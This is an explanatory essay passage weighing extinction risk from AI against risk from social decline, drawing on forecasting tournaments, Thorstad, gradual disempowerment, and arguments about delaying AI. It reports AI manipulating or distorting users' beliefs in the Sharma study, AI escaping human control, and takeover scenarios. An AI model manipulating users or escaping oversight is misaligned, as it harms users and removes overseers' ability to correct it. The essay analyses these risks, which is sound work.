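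This probably means that the superforecasters' estimate of extinction is somewhat too low. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among experts. So fast progress should raise the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of about four, but most of their disagreement with experts is about what happens once such systems exist, and the mathematics results don't bear on that.

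General forecasting skill does not settle who is right either. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of the trend. Participants who were more accurate on short-term questions did not hold consistently different views about extinction.

If humanity is still here in 2100, we will have learned very little about who estimated the risk of extinction from AI better. Someone who put the risk at 0.38% will have given survival a 99.6% chance, and someone who put it at 3% will have given survival 97%. To separate two such forecasters, we would need something like 100 independent dangers of the same kind. The chance of surviving all 100 would be about 68% if the lower figure were right and about 5% if the higher one were, but there is only one humanity to test.

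The tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts to try to get around this. Those who did so best gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, with a median of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and superforecasters did better mainly at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

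There are also reasons to distrust the experts' higher figures. According to comments on the tournament's announcement, about 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out. The commenters also discuss a test in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but neither group took that test.

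Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### The record of failed doom

People have long predicted moral ruin. *On AI Doom* quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay's remark that earlier generations had just as much apparent reason to think things were getting worse. Predictions that new technology will end the world have also failed, so it seems natural to discount both kinds.

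Failed predictions of social collapse tell us more than failed predictions of extinction. People usually outlive the fall of a society, and they or their neighbours can record who predicted it. So when many generations predict collapse and it does not happen, that is evidence against the next such prediction. But anyone who looks back on forecasts of extinction will find that they all failed, however great the danger was, because nobody would have survived a correct one.

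Smaller disasters leave witnesses, so they partly avoid this problem. If new technologies often came close to killing everyone, there should have been several accidents that killed tens of millions of people, and there haven't been. That is some reassurance, though mainly about past technologies.

Technological scares have also been rarer than people suppose. *On AI Doom* reviews the candidates. Scientists paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and agreed on safety rules the next year, but few of them feared extinction. The "millennium bug" threatened computer systems, and engineers spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing them. Physicists never took seriously the idea that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Only nuclear weapons produced a lasting fear of extinction among experts comparable to the fear of AI, and people worked hard to prevent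 nuclear war.

Suppose these had been five serious threats, each with a 10% chance of ending humanity. We would still have had a 59% chance of surviving all five. A few failed predictions can show that a risk is not close to certain, but not that it is below 10%.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is a prominent critic of high estimates. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, takes as examples Ord's one in six and a median of 19% from a 2008 conference in Oxford. His argument there is about what follows from such figures rather than whether they are too high. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the number of further centuries humanity can expect is:

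(1 − r) ÷ r

At a constant extinction risk of 20% a century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, compared with 99 at a risk of 1%. A high estimate therefore makes preventing any single danger less valuable, since something else would probably end humanity soon afterwards. People who quote high totals to show how much is at stake weaken part of their own case.

Ord replies that the present is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The tournament's forecasts slightly support this, since both groups' dates for extinction imply a falling risk. Thorstad doubts Ord's claim. The risk would have to fall enormously, to below about two in a million per century, for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years.

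Thorstad has also challenged the size of the AI estimates, arguing in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that self-improving AI systems will run into bottlenecks and that good ideas get harder to find. METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic has sped up partly answers this, since the difficulty of finding ideas has evidently not prevented the speedup. But the finding is little evidence of whether the speedup can last. Another reply is that some arguments for a high risk, including Carlsmith's, don't depend on sudden self-improvement.

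His point about other dangers counts against slow extinction in particular. At a fertility rate of 1.5, humanity would take about 1,200 years to shrink to 10,000 people. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to every century, humanity would have only an 11% chance of lasting that long.

### The ranking the estimates support

Based on the probability estimates and population calculations together, AI is more likely than social decline to cause extinction by 2100, and better polling is unlikely to change that ranking.

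The size of the gap is uncertain because estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differ by a factor of thousands. The lowest that Hadshar cites, Fodor's 0.0005% by 2120, is no higher than the invented figure for social decline above. Someone who accepts an estimate that low has little reason to rank one danger above the other.

The estimates for collapse do not support any ranking. Thorstad mentions that the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50% chance of collapsing by the end of the century, but that figure does not separate social decline from other causes. Over a thousand years or more, the ranking depends on whether fertility recovers and whether AI remains dangerous, and no forecaster has a track record on either question.

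## How social decline and AI change each other's risks

Social decline could leave a society less able to handle AI, and AI could damage that society further. Most estimates cover one danger at a time, without accounting for how changes in trust, budgets and birth rates would affect the society in which AI arrives. Treating social decline as a risk factor, in Ord's sense, gives a simple way to calculate how much it adds to the risk from AI.

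Suppose society will be either sound or fragile when very capable AI arrives. The total risk of an AI catastrophe is then:

total risk = P(sound) × P(catastrophe, if sound) + P(fragile) × P(catastrophe, if fragile)

As an illustration, if the risk is 5% in a sound society and 7% in a fragile one, and the chance of fragility is 30%, the total risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 7%, or 5.6%. If social decline raises the chance of fragility to 50%, the total rises to 6.0%. A model with more possible states of society would have one such term for each state.

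The extra 0.4 percentage points are small compared with the 5% risk that even a sound society faces. A safety measure that cut the risk by a tenth in both kinds of society would do more good than preventing the rise in fragility. But the increase is large compared with the direct risk of extinction from social decline. If one AI catastrophe in ten killed everyone, decline would add 0.04 points to the risk of extinction, 80 times the invented figure of 0.0005% for extinction through decline alone. Social decline may therefore matter more for its effect on other dangers than as a danger in its own right.

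Decline could also leave the risk from AI unchanged. Suppose it raises the chance of fragility to 50% and creates a 10% chance of a collapse so deep that chip factories close, in which case the risk from AI falls to 1%. The chance of a sound society is then 40%, and the total risk from AI is 5.6% again. Decline makes AI more dangerous if it weakens people's control over AI more than it slows the technology down.

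### How decline could make AI more dangerous

**Distrust.** If two governments agree to limit AI, each has to believe that the other is complying. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* lists conflict as a risk factor partly because it erodes this kind of trust. Within a country, people who distrust officials may ignore their warnings about AI, while people who distrust AI companies may demand strict limits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data as early signs of resistance. It defines "social singularity" as the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

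A government with a shrinking budget would find it harder to hire people who can inspect advanced AI systems, though nobody has measured how much this would add to the risk. Even a stable, rich country can struggle to regulate a large technology company. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a dispute in February 2021 over Australia's proposal to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search service before the companies and the government reached an agreement.

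**Rivalry between states.** An arms race gives each side a reason to skip safety precautions, which could raise AI risk more than distrust or weak regulation at home. But rivalry has the weakest connection to social decline, since prosperous and orderly countries compete too, and more loneliness or divorce would not obviously make them compete harder.

**Scarce workers.** Low birth rates give countries a strong reason to automate. At 1.5 children per woman, a population eventually shrinks by about 1.1% a year, so total output falls unless output per person rises at least that fast. A government with pensions to pay would find it costly to refuse machines that could replace the missing workers. Yet one of the main protections against AI is that it depends on human workers, and each essential job that machines take over weakens that protection. But this pressure builds over decades, and AI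 capabilities are changing much faster.

### Companions

AI could in turn worsen some of the conditions that people call social decline. In 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend, and the figure was 50% among daily AI users.

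Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports on a survey in which the odds of high loneliness were about 70% higher among people who used AI as a companion, after adjusting for other factors. If 25% of the others were very lonely, for example, about 36% of companion users would be. But the survey can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots, chatbots make people lonelier, or something else causes both. It also used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries.

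Other results from the survey are more reassuring. In the median country, 93% of young people had a friend they saw mostly in person, and only 4% had digital friendships but no such friend. Digital friendships therefore seemed to add to ordinary ones rather than replace them. Given the mixed evidence on whether loneliness has risen at all, one survey cannot show that AI companions are driving a trend. It also provides no evidence on whether AI companions will lead to fewer couples or births, which would matter more for the long-run population.

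In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages, and some who sent them later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

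Users tended to give above-average ratings to the conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its models on users' approval could therefore unintentionally encourage the problem. Among conversations with user feedback, those with this potential for harm also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues caution that this could reflect a change in who leaves feedback, the same ascertainment problem that affects crime and mental health records.

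### Gradual disempowerment

AI might also make people less necessary. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could permanently end human control without any AI system attempting a takeover.

They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, which gives ordinary people money to spend and gives others a reason to consider their interests. People can also exert control deliberately, for example through votes, strikes and boycotts, but these are weaker when nobody depends on the people using them.

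If AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that does not. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Governments could then raise most of their money by taxing AI profits, and would have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens.

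If the state taxed AI and shared out the money, it could solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder version of this scenario, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In the extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because machines can use the same resources more profitably.

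Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If machines can create and spread ideas by themselves, an idea could survive even if it harmed everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that "maladaptive cultural drift" may speed up, which would make Hanson's problem worse.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. Wages might vanish, but the income would go to shareholders, and loyal AI systems could invest it for them. On this view, a few people would probably end up with most of the power, unless the AI systems were misaligned. The essay estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that people would have time to notice a gradual problem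 and respond.

In *Also very rough response*, Kulveit replies that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can outlast real control. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say over them. Another commenter points out that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I was beheaded, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. This looks more like a takeover than a gradual transfer of power.

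Jedlička objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include the feedback that speeds up the loss of control but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as the machine-breaking by English textile workers in 1811 and 1812. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but expect that AI surveillance and automated security forces could make it much harder. Past uprisings are an uncertain guide because they faced human soldiers and police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

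Even loyal AI systems might not solve the problem. In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines rival states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. Better diplomats might find a settlement or cleverer ways to commit their states to threats. The co-author is unsure whether such conflicts get easier to resolve as everyone becomes more capable.

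The critics give good reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power. But if a few hundred owners and officials permanently controlled everything, everyone else would be almost as badly off.

### Could AI break societies before it takes over?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption could each gradually weaken institutions and trust until a modest shock caused a collapse from which civilization could not recover.

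Some people expect this kind of breakdown before AI is capable of a takeover. One essayist argues that social media algorithms already spread divisive issues because they hold people's attention, while AI-written scams and spam make it harder to trust anyone. In this account, societies become less able to cooperate just as they need to deal with more dangerous AI. The essayist gives a 31% chance that large parts of Western civilization will collapse by 2033 if such systems remain unaligned, and a 92% chance by 2070.

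The mechanism is plausible, but these probabilities are far too high for the evidence behind them. They rely partly on the idea that empires last about 250 years, which larger samples do not support. The definition of collapse also includes hyperinflation, although Germany's republic survived it in 1923. The essayist cites the fall in American life expectancy up to 2021 as a warning sign, but American death rates have since fallen to a record low.

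### AI as a remedy

AI could also prevent some of the harm from falling birth rates. Machines could care for the old, maintain roads and pipes, and do research that a shrinking population would otherwise leave undone. If they could replace human researchers completely, the innovation pause that Hanson predicts need not happen. This would give people more time to raise the birth rate without becoming poorer, though it would not raise the rate by itself.

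In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson suggests that AI could restore the competition between cultures that he thinks humanity has lost. Most people oppose letting markets shape much more of human life, but seem more willing to let them shape AI. Groups of AI systems with useful habits would then grow at the expense of others, fast enough to end cultural drift. This would work only if AI reaches roughly human level before today's civilization declines too far.

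Hanson sees two ways people could prevent this. If they love AI too much, they may give it the same protections from competition that people have. If they fear it too much, they may force it to follow human culture and so stop it from developing better habits of its own. He hopes for an attitude between the two.

This remedy closely resembles the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A reader of the post objected that the most competitive AI cultures would be those that cut humans out altogether. Hanson's proposal might save a civilization that keeps growing and inventing, but people might have no say in it. Someone mainly worried about human extinction or disempowerment could reasonably consider the proposal worse than the social decline it is meant to fix.

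### Whether to delay AI

People who think social decline is the larger danger have a reason to want AI soon, since it could help reverse the decline. Those who think AI is the larger danger would rather wait, because they consider a few more years of low birth rates less important than making AI systems safer.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Asteroids and nuclear war are examples, because each extra year brings another chance of disaster. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Waiting does not add to a step risk, and can reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

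McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he calculated that all state risks combined add only about 0.003% a year. On those figures, delaying superintelligence by a year reduces risk about 300 times as much as it adds.

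Other new technologies make the choice harder, because a well-aligned superintelligence might help people handle them. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future technologies add up to about 8% over a century, or roughly 0.08 points a year if the risk is spread evenly. If social decline took 20 years to raise the chance of fragility from 30% to 50% in the example above, it would add another 0.02 points a year. Delay would then add about 0.1 points of risk a year in total, still far less than McAleese's benefit of one point.

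That gain depends on his high starting figure. If a year of research removes one-fiftieth of the initial risk, as he estimates, a starting risk of 5.6% falls by only about 0.11 percentage points a year, and delay would barely be worthwhile. The case for waiting is strongest for people who think the danger from AI is high and research can quickly reduce it. Social decline accounts for only about a fifth of the risk from waiting in this example, so other technologies matter more to the decision.

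Low fertility leaves much more time to act than AI does. The world's population will probably not peak before the 2050s, so a ten-year pause in AI development beginning now would end while the population was still growing. If AI would eventually bring fertility back to replacement, and each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller, as estimated earlier, a ten-year pause would make it about 7% smaller. That would be a real loss, but it would not bring extinction noticeably closer. A pause that turned into a permanent ban would do much more harm, because people might never get the remedy.

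A government can also end a pause that proves too expensive, whereas it may be unable to shut down an AI system that has escaped human control. But a pause does little good if safety research stops as well, or if a less careful country keeps developing AI.

Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly into either of Bostrom's categories. It has no single moment of danger to prepare for, and the risk could keep growing as long as people handed more decisions to machines. Delaying more capable AI would help only if people used the time to secure their influence, for example by deciding who will own the machines and which decisions must stay with humans.
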